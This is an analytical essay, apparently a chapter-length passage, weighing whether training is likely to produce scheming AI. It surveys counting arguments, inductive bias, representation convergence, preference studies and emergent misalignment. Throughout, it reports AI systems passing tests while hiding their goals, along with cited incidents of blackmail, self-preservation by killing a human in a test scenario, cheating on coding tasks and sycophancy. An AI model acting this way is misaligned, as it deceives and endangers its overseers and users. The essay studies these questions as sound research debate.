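The *strict counting argument* compares the goals that would lead an AI to score well in training. An AI that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to do this, such as getting a high score. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because almost any such goal gives it a reason to score well. So most minds that score well are schemers, and, other things equal, we should expect training to produce one.

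According to the *hazy counting argument*, there seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why it won't happen. The argument doesn't rely on an actual count. Carlsmith finds this version more convincing, though he admits that it is "not especially principled".

Both are better arguments for (b) than the size of mind space. They concern only minds that have already done well in training, so pointing out that training selects among minds doesn't rebut them. According to both, training can't distinguish the minds we want from the many others that would behave the same way.

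Carlsmith notes that people sometimes present the strict argument as one about simplicity. He draws on the work of Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write an algorithm down. A schemer's goal can take very little code to write down, so if training favours short code, it might favour schemers. Carlsmith thinks such discussions are often vague about what simplicity is and how training selects for it.

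### Four-digit addition

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* answers with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false. A network *overfits* when it gets its training examples right but does badly on new ones. It has to compute something fairly specific to generalise, that is, to do well on new examples, but it can do almost anything on them and still overfit, so there are many more ways to overfit than to generalise. By this argument, we should expect training to produce networks that overfit.

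Researchers used to take this worry seriously. A popular 2006 textbook illustrated it by fitting curves to points. Infinitely many polynomials pass exactly through any set of points, and almost all of them predict the next point very badly.

Belrose and Pope work out what the argument predicts for a real experiment, in which Caballero and colleagues (2022) trained a network to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible problems. The answers run from 0 to 19,998, so a complete table of answers, right or wrong, has 100 million entries with 19,999 options for each. This gives

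19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10^430,100,828 possible tables

Writing down just one of them would take about 179 megabytes. The network trained on only 992 problems. The number of tables that get all 992 right is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 2.75 × 10^430,096,561

So the training data rule out all but one table in about 10^4,267, and still leave a number with more than 430 million digits. Belrose and Pope tried to calculate what share of the remaining tables would also get more than half of the new problems right, but their software rounded the answer to zero. A rough estimate is possible by hand. With n new problems, there are at most 2^n ways to choose which ones the table gets right, and the chance of getting any particular half of them right is 19,999^(−n/2). For n of about 100 million,

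2^n × 19,999^(−n/2) ≈ 10^(−185,000,000)

If training were equally likely to produce any of the tables that fit the data, we would never see a network learn to add. But in the experiment, the network did generalise to new problems.

The counting argument also implies that larger networks will generalise worse, because they can represent more functions, most of them useless on new data. But according to Belrose and Pope, when engineers scale the training settings properly, wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones and never worse. They also cite John Miller and colleagues, who found that, across many tasks and model designs, performance on familiar data strongly predicts performance on data that look fairly different.

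Networks can represent functions that fit their training examples but fail on new ones, so an inability to represent bad functions doesn't explain why networks generalise. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by "poisoning" networks. Training normally adjusts a network to reduce the loss, a number that measures its errors. The researchers added a term to the loss that rewarded the network for doing badly on a separate set of examples. The poisoned networks got nearly all the training examples right but scored below 53% on new ones, in a task where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training on the same task produced a network with 98.5% accuracy on new examples. The poisoned networks' settings differed little from those that ordinary training passed through, yet ordinary training never ended at a bad network.

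Belrose and Pope conclude that we can't infer "training will probably produce X" from "there are more networks with X". They trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which leads to well-known paradoxes, and they doubt that minds have separable goals that could be counted. They also reject the hazy version of the argument. Many researchers once expected networks to overfit because there seemed to be "lots of ways" to do so, and experience has contradicted them. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously in future AIs at perhaps 0.1% or less.

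A character in the dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* makes the same point with more impressive examples. The vast majority of programs don't produce fluent English or photorealistic pictures, but training has found programs that do.

### Turner's memo

Turner wrote a memo in 2024 after reading a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay. He agrees that the argument fails but puts more weight on a different objection, that it counts functions instead of network settings. Training adjusts a network's settings, so the argument should consider the share of possible settings that lead to scheming. Some evidence suggests that a function's share of these settings is a good approximation to the chance that training will find it. Estimating this share is much harder than counting functions, because it requires knowing how many ways a network can implement each behaviour, which depends on the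 network's design.

He writes with some regret that he spent thousands of hours on theorems about power-seeking and published two papers of what he now calls irrelevant counting arguments. He came to think that the field had relied too much on such arguments. Without the counting argument, he says, scheming is much less probable, and researchers could learn from experiments on AIs without assuming that the AIs are deceiving them.

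Despite its broad tone, Turner's memo covers only models that learn to predict text and then receive light training from human ratings. It excludes systems that people deliberately train to act on their own, and it doesn't argue that alignment is easy. When another researcher asked him about training AIs for a very long time on demanding tasks until they learn to pursue outcomes in all sorts of circumstances, Turner agreed that it could be a very bad idea: "You train for agency, you might well get agency". The same researcher put the chance of scheming in the lightly trained case at around 5%, which is low but hardly reassuring. Developers now rely much more on training for long tasks than they did when Turner wrote, so his exception covers much of what they build.

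### Counting with the bias of training

Hubinger replied that his argument had always counted algorithms, or programs, rather than functions. He gives short programs more weight. If we count this way, we should expect networks to generalise, as the addition problem shows.

Suppose every program has a weight that halves with each extra bit of length. A program that stores the 992 training answers needs about 14.3 bits for each, or 14,200 bits in total, whatever it does with the other problems. If a program that actually adds takes 1,000 bits, it has at least 2^13,000 times as much weight as all the programs that store the answers put together, even though they vastly outnumber it.

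Real networks seem to be biased in roughly this way. The number of functions grows exponentially with their complexity, and the networks' bias towards simple functions appears to offset that growth. A training method's tendency to favour some of the solutions that fit the data is called its *inductive bias*. The fact that networks learn to add therefore doesn't refute a count that includes this bias.

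Turner was unpersuaded. Hubinger says that nobody understands the space of network settings well enough to count over it effectively, and Turner thinks that a count over idealised programs weighted by length has even less to do with real networks than a count of functions does. He is right that the argument now depends on a substitute for the networks that matter. Belrose and Pope did, however, refute a version of the argument that Hubinger doesn't hold. Once everyone agrees to weight the possibilities by the bias of training, the remaining disagreement is an empirical one about which goals that bias favours.

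Weighting minds by the length of their programs might favour bad ones. One commenter imagined a program containing the words "the goal is", followed by whatever stray bits happen to be in the computer's memory. This program is shorter than one that says "the goal is helpfulness", and the stray bits could spell "aardvark", "abacus" or anything else. Favouring short programs therefore still allows many strange goals, because there are many ways to fill the blank. The commenter accepted that real networks have to be fast as well as short, and that this counts against deception, because a deceiver must keep track of both the truth and its story. But he thought the penalty might be tiny.

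Belrose and Pope think the bias works against scheming. Deep networks behave somewhat like a collection of shallower ones, which would make the long chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to need hard to implement. Networks are also biased toward functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little. A schemer has to behave well until a subtle cue indicates that it could get away with a takeover, and then behave completely differently. The point about depth is weaker for systems that write out intermediate steps and read them back, since they can run the network many times in a row. The point about sudden changes is better, but a schemer may pursue the same goal throughout while only its circumstances change. Whether that counts as a small or large change depends on how the network represents what it is doing.

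Belrose and Pope also parody the argument from simplicity. An overfitting network could give the same constant answer to every new problem, which is simpler than adding, so simplicity should favour overfitting. Carlsmith objected that a function that fits all the training examples and then switches to a constant isn't simple, because it has to contain both parts and the switch. The calculation with stored answers supports his objection.

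### What the addition test leaves out

Another reader of the essay objected that training networks well was never trivial. The first attempts probably went wrong in various ways, including overfitting, and people then worked out how to avoid these problems. Their later success doesn't show that it was unreasonable to expect the problems. With scheming, we don't yet know which techniques work, and if Yudkowsky is right, we may not get a second attempt.

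This objection has some merit, because engineers tried many designs and we hear mostly about the ones that succeeded. But the poisoned networks suggest that, with current methods, making a network fail so completely takes deliberate effort. The objection is more useful if it leads us to ask how engineers knew they had succeeded. They tested the network on examples they had held back and saw its errors. The same check works for scheming only if a schemer does worse on some test that people can run.

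This is the main weakness of the parallel. Testing a network on new addition problems that resemble the old ones can reveal that it merely memorised answers, but a schemer would pass the same test. As the commenter with the aardvark put it, every goal is compatible with the problems solved in training, because a sufficiently clever mind with any goal has reason to solve them. Success on held-out data of the same kind shows that the AI can do the task, but it is much weaker evidence about what the AI would do in a situation unlike any it has met, such as one where nobody could stop it.

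A video game experiment shows how this can go wrong and how easily people can sometimes fix it. Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained an AI to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to go right, and ignored the coin when they moved it. Moving the coin in only a couple of per cent of the training episodes was enough to correct this. As a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out, the AI learned none of the astronomically many crazy rules that would also have matched those few altered episodes.

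The fix worked because the two rules led to different moves in the altered episodes, so training could reward one and not the other. The AI in the game also did not know that it was in training. A mind that did know might learn from the altered episodes to fetch the coin only when somebody was watching. The commenter who made the point about compatible goals conceded that it hardly applies to systems too simple to think of this. We need experiments to find out how much the point applies to the language models that people train now.

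Carlsmith replied to the essay with an example about restaurants. Bob lives in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, and he ate out on Saturday. Knowing nothing about his tastes, Carlsmith would give a substantial probability to Chinese food. Suppose we then learn that the city also has a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, and that Bob went golfing last week. Counting venues would have led us to expect the cinema, but Carlsmith sees little reason to stop expecting that Bob ate Chinese food, because golf tells us almost nothing about his taste in restaurants.

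If we had seen Bob hunt for a Mexican restaurant in another city full of Chinese ones, the number of Chinese restaurants here would be a weaker guide to where he will eat. Carlsmith challenges Belrose and Pope to say whether the overfitting evidence resembles this case. To show that it does, they need a property that training demonstrably prefers and that networks which generalise share with non-schemers. The obvious candidate is simplicity, but simplicity may favour schemers.

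The challenge is a good one, and the hazy argument is still a reason to take scheming seriously before other evidence comes in, though it carries little weight afterwards. Carlsmith says he would be happy to pay less attention to the counts if he had real evidence about Bob's tastes or about the inductive bias of training. For example, if he knew that Bob hated Chinese food, he would stop guessing that Bob would choose a Chinese restaurant, even if there were a thousand of them.

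### Bits that the data already supply

In 2023, before Belrose and Pope's essay, Soares discussed the same problem with Ronny Fernandez, whose conversations with Pope had made him somewhat less pessimistic. They discussed *alignment by default* in a very strong sense, where someone takes any model that performs well at some task, makes no attempt to give it good values, and hopes that it has them anyway.

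Fernandez said he used to put the odds of this at about 2^-10,000, and would still defend such a number for a search through Python programs. Soares took the reasoning to be that human values take about 10,000 bits to write down, so a randomly drawn program has about one chance in 2^10,000 of containing them.

Soares thought that even a rough model should instead count the *further* bits needed to specify human values, V, given the large body of observations, D, that the AI has to fit. This is the conditional complexity K(V|D), which appeared earlier with a record of people in place of D. People don't train an AI and then add values chosen by coin tosses. An AI that fits D already contains whatever it needs to know about people to do so.

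The reason is a short calculation. With weights that favour short programs, the minds that fit the data weigh about 2^-K(D), and those that fit the data and also have the values V weigh about 2^-K(D,V), where K(D,V) is the length of the shortest program that produces both. Up to small corrections,

share of the minds fitting D that have values V ≈ 2^-K(D,V) ÷ 2^-K(D) ≈ 2^-K(V|D)

Suppose V takes 10,000 bits to specify from scratch, but a model trained on human writing has to represent what people want so well that another 30 bits would be enough to point to it. The share is then 2^-30, or about one in a billion. If 5 bits are enough, the share is one in 32. K(V) is 10,000 bits in both cases, so we can learn very little about the share from the length of a full list of human values.

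A small K(V|D) doesn't make V the most likely goal, because the same data also shorten the descriptions of its rivals. If "whatever these people would rate highly" took 3 bits and "whatever these people would want on reflection" took 5, the first would be four times as common. But the formula counts only V, and the other members of the acceptable set would add to the total.

Soares still expected the number of further bits to be large. He could see enough ways for a model to perform well that he imagined at least 33 "knobs" with at least ten settings each. All of them have to be set correctly before the AI does anything valuable with the stars. If the knobs are independent and every setting is equally likely, the chance is 10^-33, or about 2^-110.

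The result is extremely sensitive to both assumptions. The table keeps the knobs independent and changes only the chance of getting each one right.

| Chance of getting each knob right | Chance of getting all 33 right |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10^33 |
| 50% | about 1 in 9 billion |
| 90% | about 3% |
| 99% | about 72% |

Links between the knobs could matter just as much, as they did for the hundred yes-or-no features. If each knob has a 10% chance of being set right, the chance that all 33 are set right could be as high as 10%. So the number of knobs matters much less than how strongly the data push each one towards the right setting.

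Soares gave several reasons why the real chance must be higher than 2^-100, which he didn't offer as betting odds. Any attempt to align the AI makes the situation completely different from alignment by default. The knobs might be correlated for some reason. He might also be wrong about the biases of training, and the chance of that is far greater than 2^-100. He had wanted to find out whether he and Fernandez disagreed about the difference between counting programs by length and counting models by how easily training reaches them.

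One critic still found this kind of talk alarming. He said that Fernandez had apparently changed his estimate by thousands of orders of magnitude, which should almost never happen to someone who assigns probabilities sensibly, and had then made another claim of the same form. Others answered that 2^-10,000 was only the probability implied by one model, assuming the model was right, and that Fernandez's actual odds would have been quite different. The critic said that he wouldn't have minded "one half-baked heuristic", but he objected to calling such things models and then letting them influence decisions far more than they deserve.

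Arithmetic supports the critic. Suppose someone is 99% sure of the model with 33 independent knobs, and thinks the AI has a 50% chance of being acceptable if the model is wrong. The overall chance is then about 0.5%, and almost all of it comes from the 1% of doubt. Changing the model's figure from 2^-110 to 2^-10,000 wouldn't noticeably change the total. Someone who wants to know how worried to be should therefore think much more about what happens if the model is wrong than about its exponent.

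Two other objections were more practical. The first was that the same reasoning would have shown that GPT-3, an early large language model, was impossible, because there are more useless tricks for predicting text well than useful ones. The second was that people can test the reasoning by training several models separately and comparing how they behave in new situations. If there are many different ways to do well in training, the models should behave very differently. This test would be informative about today's models, although the models could agree with one another and all be wrong in the same way.

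Like many people, Fernandez agreed that alignment by default was very unlikely, but sometimes thought that training an AI on a great many examples of what we want might work. Soares doubted it, because there would still be many ways to do well on the examples. He doesn't think alignment is all that hard, but he expects disaster because there are many obstacles and humanity will probably fail to overcome at least one.

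### When selection outweighs a tiny share

Bayes' rule shows what a small starting share can and can't do. Let people test minds and keep only those that pass. Then

odds of acceptable to unacceptable, among minds that pass = starting odds × (chance that an acceptable mind passes ÷ chance that an unacceptable one passes)

Suppose that one mind in 2^100, or about one in 10^30, is acceptable initially. Every acceptable mind passes every test, and an unacceptable one passes each test with probability 1/2, independently of the others. Each test a mind passes then doubles the odds that it is acceptable. The last column shows the result if one unacceptable mind in a million recognises that it is being tested and always passes.

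| Tests passed | Odds, if every unacceptable mind risks failing | Odds, if one in a million always passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 10^30 | 1 to 10^30 |
| 50 | 1 to 10^15 | 1 to 10^24 |
| 100 | even | 1 to 10^24 |
| 120 | a million to 1 | 1 to 10^24 |

In the middle column, a hundred easy tests are enough to offset a share of one acceptable mind in 10^30, and another twenty make an acceptable mind almost certain. This kind of selection is how training can find a program that speaks English, and it makes the size of the space look unimportant. In the last column, the tests soon remove every mind they can, and running more tests after that makes no difference.

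Addition belongs in the middle column. A random wrong table has only one chance in 19,999 of getting a new problem right, so seven correct answers provide as much evidence as the hundred tests. A mind that behaves well because it expects to be tested belongs in the last column, because we would learn nothing new about it from seven million more tests of the same kind.

The starting share still matters there, but it should be the share of acceptable minds among those the process tends to produce. Suppose training on human text yields an acceptable mind 10% of the time, and one in a million of the others can fool every test. The odds that a mind that passes is acceptable are then about 100,000 to 1. If all the others can fool the tests, the odds stay at 1 to 9. Both results are consistent with claim (a), even if it is true to thirty decimal places.

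The calculation treats training as a filter, which is only roughly right, because training changes a single network step by step, so the order of events can matter. Carlsmith's report includes two arguments for scheming that depend on the path training takes. A network might pick up a stray goal early on and, once it understands its situation, behave well to protect that goal. Or, late in training, turning the network into a schemer might be the smallest change that earns it the highest reward. Neither argument requires schemers to be common in the space of minds, just as legs didn't have to be common in the space of genomes for evolution to produce them.

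## What trained models show about where minds land

The chance that people will build a machine with acceptable values depends on which minds training tends to produce, and people can now examine some of them. Quintin Pope, who with Belrose wrote the 2024 essay on counting arguments, expects these minds to lie close together and fairly near to us. He rejects Yudkowsky's picture of humanity as a dot inside a huge sphere, because real data with many dimensions rarely fill a sphere and usually gather along thin strands with empty space between them. He cites a training technique that keeps a network with about 30 million adjustable numbers on a surface of at most 40 dimensions. He adds that few learning methods work well, that brains and leading AI systems both learn mostly by prediction and a little from reward, and that most of the training data come from human writing.

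Even if trained systems occupy only a thin region of mind space, that region could be far from human minds. Pope's argument therefore works only if separately trained systems resemble people, as well as one another, in the ways that matter for values.

### Do networks come to represent the world alike?

When a network processes a picture or a sentence, it turns it into a long list of numbers, its *representation* of that input. The numbers in two networks can't be compared directly, but one can check whether both networks represent the same pairs of inputs as similar. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks increasingly do, and that as they grow, networks trained on different data with different objectives converge on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows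 of real things, which in this case correspond to images and text.

The main measure finds the k nearest neighbours of each item in each network and counts how many the two networks share:

agreement = average over all items of (number of shared neighbours ÷ k)

Identical arrangements score 1, and unrelated ones score about k divided by the number of items. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on a wide range of visual tasks agreed with one another more than the weak ones did. Huh and colleagues then gave vision networks pictures from Wikipedia and language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its arrangement of the captions matched the vision networks' arrangement of the pictures. But the score reached only 0.16, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that shows strong or weak agreement.

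They also proved that convergence would happen in an idealised world, where every event has exactly one picture and one description. Some networks learn by telling observations that occur close together from observations that don't. With enough data, such a network ends up with

similarity of a and b = log(P(a given b nearby) ÷ P(a)) + a constant

The right-hand side depends only on how often events occur together, so a network that sees pictures and one that reads descriptions learn the same similarities. In the real world, though, pictures and descriptions don't always carry the same information. No picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a description of a solar eclipse leaves out much of what it is like to watch one.

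Later tests have narrowed the claim. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that larger networks can look more alike by chance. Some measures rise when the lists of numbers get longer, and a network with more layers offers more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, measured how high the score still went, and counted only the excess. Across 204 pairs of networks, a standard measure of overall similarity correlated with the language model's ability at 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. The networks increasingly agreed on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart the items are.

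In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) suspected that this comparison mixed up two differences, because the overall measures differed from the neighbour measure in using distances as well as in scope. They linked all the items into a single network with the smallest possible total length, and checked which links two models shared. After the same correction, agreement on these links also rose with the models' capacity, but it weakened as they required the link lengths to match more closely. So part of the overall arrangement does converge, even though the distances mostly don't.

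A more serious problem is that the original test used only 1,024 pictures. In a collection that small, two networks may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave*, a vision network and a language model's agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Given a photograph of a car, the vision network could now find another car in the same pose, while the language model found a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of vision networks still agreed with each other, and agreement between vision and language held steady when the neighbourhood grew with the collection, to 1% of all items. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of network share broad categories but arrange the items within each category differently. They also found that the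 gains in agreement from stronger language models level off among recent models.

This is good evidence that separately trained networks agree about the coarse structure of human photographs and text, but weaker evidence about minds in general. Huh and colleagues point out that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people, so the results may reflect the researchers' taste, and that systems built for one narrow job may not converge. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is still no consensus on what the networks are converging to. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), measures of this sort can't determine what a representation is about. Fodor's frog example raises the same difficulty, because two frogs could respond identically to everything in the pond and nobody could say whether they represent flies or black dots.

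*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) solves a simplified model in which networks converge perfectly on a shared representation. Most of the settings that fit the data best lack this representation, but the ordinary training method, which reduces errors in small, noisy steps, reaches the rare settings that have it. Counting the best settings and expecting training to pick a typical one would therefore give the wrong prediction in this model.

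However closely networks converge in this sense, the convergence is in how they describe the world, not in their goals. An AI whose only goal was to count grains of sand, to use Bostrom's example, would also benefit from an accurate model of the world, including the people who might switch it off. If networks converge because one representation serves many tasks, that representation should serve bad goals as well as good ones.

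### Asking models what they prefer

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for goals more directly. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders, because a model may simply favour whatever comes first. Then they fitted a utility function that allows for inconsistent answers. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and

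P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns a difference into a probability. If two outcomes have the same average, a model should choose each half the time. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, it should choose the one with the higher average about 84% of the time.

Larger models' choices fitted this pattern better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model chose x over y, y over z and z over x. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The models' utilities also became more similar as the models grew. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learn from much of the same text.

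Some of what the models agreed on would please a supporter of human values, and some wouldn't. Larger models generally gave low utility to outcomes in which an AI gains power by force. They also gave lower utility to futures in which someone had changed their values, which is what the standard argument about Gandhi's pill predicts. For GPT-4o, the researchers fitted a curve of the form

U(N lives) = a × ln(N) + b

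to each nationality, and compared the curves. By this method, the model would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

Critics questioned such a literal reading of the numbers. The prompt described the two options as "observations about the state of the world", so a model might treat them as news instead of choosing whom to save. One critic reworded the question and reran the experiment on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, and the preferences between nationalities and between religions became much weaker. One of the researchers replied that the new wording describes different states of the world, which may well deserve different utilities. But he accepted that the models have no single utility function, and reported that letting them reason before they answer brings the exchange rates much closer to one for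 one. Another critic said that multiple-choice answers can't show that a system maximises anything, and that the evidence would have to come from seeing it act consistently in varied settings where its actions have consequences.

Later work bears out much of this criticism. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of choices not used in the fitting, and never fewer than 88.9%. But the study also reports a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared the principles that models state with those that govern their choices in particular scenarios. Of its three models, one gave answers too neutral to count as stating a principle, and the other two shifted with context in different ways.

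The coherence is therefore well established, at least for answers to this type of question, so "a mind with no preferences" is a poor description of these models. But a consistent ranking of 500 sentences falls short of the value system in premise 2, which is supposed to determine what a capable mind would do with the world.

### Knowing human values and acting on them

A mind can know what people value without caring about it. Tests of moral judgement measure what a system knows more reliably than whether it cares, because an indifferent system that wanted to pass would give the same answers as one that cared.

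Even models' knowledge of human moral judgements is uneven. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) examined dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Larger models came closer to human judgements, but slowly, with an exponent of 0.10. If the gap shrinks in proportion to size raised to the power −0.10, a model must be about a thousand (2^10) times as large to halve it. Models that reason at length did better, and their advantage was larger among small models. The study suggests that larger models may be approaching a shared moral outlook that reflects the variety of their training data, or may only be getting more consistent.

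Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave models a questionnaire based on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory that moral judgement rests on several separate concerns, such as care, fairness and loyalty. The models differed from one another and from a representative sample of people, and the differences grew as the models became more capable. This is hard to reconcile with the convergence that Mazeika and colleagues report. But the two studies addressed different questions, and how similar two minds are depends on what one compares, as Goetz's objection about *Hamlet* and the menu showed.

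*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that a model's verdicts on moral dilemmas changed with the language of the question, with little sign of a value structure that all the languages shared. *Value Entanglement* (2026) tested models on sentences for which people's ratings of morality and of grammar were unrelated. Many open models, unlike the closed ones, rated an act as morally worse when the sentence describing it contained more grammatical mistakes. Nobody writing down human values from memory would make that error, so it supports Grace's point that systems that learn from data go wrong in different ways from people who make lists.

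Models also make mistakes about the wishes of particular people. Suppose a model predicts that someone would pay $50 for one lamp and $30 for another. It should then predict that the person would pay $20 to swap the second lamp for the first. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested judgements like these and concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarise them. A machine that cared only about this person's wishes, but relied on such judgements to learn them, would be working from an inconsistent account.

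There is less evidence on whether this knowledge guides what models do. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which larger models matched human moral and political values more closely, and people rated some models' moral advice as highly as that of professional ethicists. Other studies it summarises found that some models endorsed principles that did not match their verdicts on concrete cases, and that some fitted their justifications to whoever seemed to be asking. People do both of these things, but one would also expect them from a system that had learned how people talk about morality without being firmly committed to any of it. To tell whether a model has such a commitment, one needs cases in which acting on a value means giving up something else it pursues.

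### One bad habit and many bad answers

Researchers have studied how a model's values are connected by deliberately damaging them. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant that responds to coding requests with insecure code and does not warn the user. The examples contained nothing about ethics or politics, but the trained model gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, saying for instance that AIs should enslave humans. Its answers were malicious about 20% of the time on a selected set of eight questions, while the original model's never were. The researchers called this effect *emergent misalignment*. In a control experiment, they trained the model on the same code but had the users in the examples explain that they needed it for a computer security class, and the model did not become malicious.

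Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied why the damage is broad but uneven. They varied the schedule of one such training run, looking for a version that learned the narrow task equally well but did less harm elsewhere, and found no strong example. But they could partly predict how badly the model would answer a question after the harmful training from the internal activity that the question caused beforehand. The training also shifted the model's internal activity in similar directions for the practice examples and the unrelated questions.

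These experiments show that a small amount of training can cause a large change in conduct, since a few thousand lines of bad code made a model behave badly on subjects the code never mentioned. One can read this as evidence that good values are fragile, but it does not test premise 4, which concerns strong optimisation for slightly wrong values. Nobody has let these models optimise a future, and their changed values are more than slightly wrong, since a model that recommends enslaving people is far from human values by any standard.

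The other reading is that different kinds of good conduct go together, and so do different kinds of bad conduct. If a model's values were a hundred independent features, training it on insecure code would change only the one for code. The control experiment suggests that the model generalized from the assistant's apparent willingness to harm the user, not from the faulty code itself. Human writing is full of characters who are careless of others in many ways at once, so a model trained on it can easily move from one vice to the others.

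The second reading fits the evidence better, and it has mixed consequences for the argument from mind space. The training text contains the information about human values needed to link features in helpful ways, so developers may not have to get every part of human value right separately. But because features are linked, getting one wrong may make many others wrong too. The resulting mind is a recognisable villain with an interest in people, not an indifferent maker of paperclips. It is closer to "abhorrent in itself" than to "worthless" in the earlier classification of futures.

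### Human drives or alien ones?

Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect any such resemblance to last. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that machines made by anything like present methods will have preferences that are complicated, almost impossible to predict and "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours. They also argue that once such machines are stronger than humanity, they will kill everyone as a side effect of getting what they want. This argument combines claims (b) and (c), and it is based more on how training works than on the size of mind space.

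Its online appendix lists six kinds of evidence that current systems have alien drives. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail and wrote computer worms in tests. Several models chose to kill a human to preserve themselves in an invented scenario. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks, and Grok called itself "MechaHitler". ChatGPT became sycophantic after an update, and chatbots drew some users into delusion, psychosis or suicide.

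Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that everything on the list is distinctly human. People blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was human too, so they argue that the evidence better fits a theory of human drives. They add that such behaviour is rare, that millions of people use these systems every day in situations absent from the training data, and that users rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. All three work at Mechanize and have a stake in the answer, because critics have told the company that its work will destroy the world.

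Their point about the list is good, since nothing on it looks like a wish to count sand grains. But the "human drives" theory would fit almost any behavior, because people have done nearly everything that a language model can describe. A system with alien aims that had learned how to act from human text would also lie and threaten in human ways. Nor are human drives automatically safe. A reader of the essay remarked that a single superintelligent human with selfish preferences might be disastrous too, which is a practical version of Carlsmith's worry about other people's hearts.

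Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to models' everyday friendliness, because developers trained the models repeatedly until they sounded friendly. They say many goals could lead a system to play a friendly role, and most of those goals turn out badly when something pursues them hard. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say the same of a coworker who brings cookies to the office. Most possible goals that involve sharing cookies may not be generous, but nobody should suspect poison without specific evidence. The comparison shows that counting possible goals establishes little by itself. But we trust the coworker because we have known many people and have some idea how often they poison one another. We can't assume that experience applies to AI, because how far machines resemble people is the point in dispute.

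### What evolution can teach about training

The book's main theoretical support is an analogy with natural selection, which "trained" our ancestors to leave descendants but produced creatures that love ice cream and use contraception. Tastes that aided reproduction on the savannah no longer reliably did so once people could make new things. On this view, training will likewise give machines drives that match its objective only while the machines are weak.

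Pope thinks the analogy compares the wrong things. He sorts what goes into a mind into three levels.

| Level | In humans | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the mind has learned | Connections between brain cells | The network's weights |
| Applies it to the present situation | Activity of brain cells | Activations |

Evolution changes only the top row. It can't pass on the skills and values that a person learns in a lifetime, so each generation has to learn them again. Training a network changes the middle row directly. A modern person who likes ice cream acquired that taste by growing up in the modern environment, rather than by growing up in the ancient one and then moving. In Pope's account, people come to want ice cream because they eat it and their brains reward them for it. The lesson for AI is then the ordinary one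 of not rewarding a system for bad actions. He grants that this is hard in practice, since developers often use a learned reward function without knowing exactly what it rewards.

Barnett and colleagues make the same distinction and think that learning within a lifetime is the better comparison. They say that in this sense you do get what you train for, since a child raised in a culture where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too.

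Yudkowsky had discussed this kind of example with Scott Alexander, who asked why an AI could not learn a rule against stealing as most children do. Yudkowsky answered that children are born with much of what they need to learn it. He compared this to animals that grow thicker fur in cold weather. The cold doesn't contain the design of the fur, and a different species would freeze in it. He estimated that the human genome's three billion letters, at two bits each, hold 750 megabytes. If nine-tenths of that is junk and a tenth of the rest wires the brain, about 7.5 megabytes remain. He thinks those megabytes contain the parts from which human morality is built, and that they were shaped by ancestral conditions that no AI training will reproduce, such as a long contest between cheats and people trying to detect them.

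This weakens the example about lending, because the child has the same inherited parts as the people whose culture it learns. But it doesn't support the analogy with evolution. If different innate equipment makes a human childhood a poor guide to machines, natural selection is also a poor guide, because its method differs at least as much. Yudkowsky also hasn't shown that a learner needs the original parts to acquire what people built from them. Language models learned grammar from text without inherited speech organs or an infancy.

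The two sides also agree that optimising a system for an objective doesn't make the system want that objective. Pope says that language models predict text but don't take creative opportunities to make text more predictable, just as water runs downhill without digging out lake beds to get lower. He expects a system's goals to come from the mostly human patterns in its training data, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect goals that nobody would have guessed.

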